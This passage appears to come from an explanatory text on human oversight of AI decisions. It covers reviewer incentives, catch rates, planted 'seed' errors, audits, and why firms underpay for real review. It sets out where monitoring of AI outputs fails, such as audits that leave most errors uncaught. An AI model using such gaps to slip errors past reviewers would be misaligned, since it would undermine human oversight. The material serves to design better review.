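Giving this reviewer more time has no effect unless missed errors are also more likely to be discovered, and audits without more time leave three in four errors uncaught. If managers also made each override as painful as losing $500, the catch rate would be zero in every cell of the table, because finding an error would be as bad for the reviewer as missing it. Real reviewers are also motivated by professional pride, so a cap can help more than the table suggests.

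Seeds and audits make up for each other's weaknesses. Seeds reveal the catch rate within weeks, but only for the kinds of mistakes that someone thought to plant. Audits of real decisions find errors slowly, but they can uncover new kinds, which the employer can then use as seeds. Sending only uncertain cases to people frees time for both, but the auditors also need to sample the cases the AI decided alone.

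A firm that bears little of the loss from missed errors may buy prompts and training, which are cheap and easy to show to a regulator. It has little reason to pay for reading time or independent audits until a charge, a court or a customer makes those errors more expensive for it.
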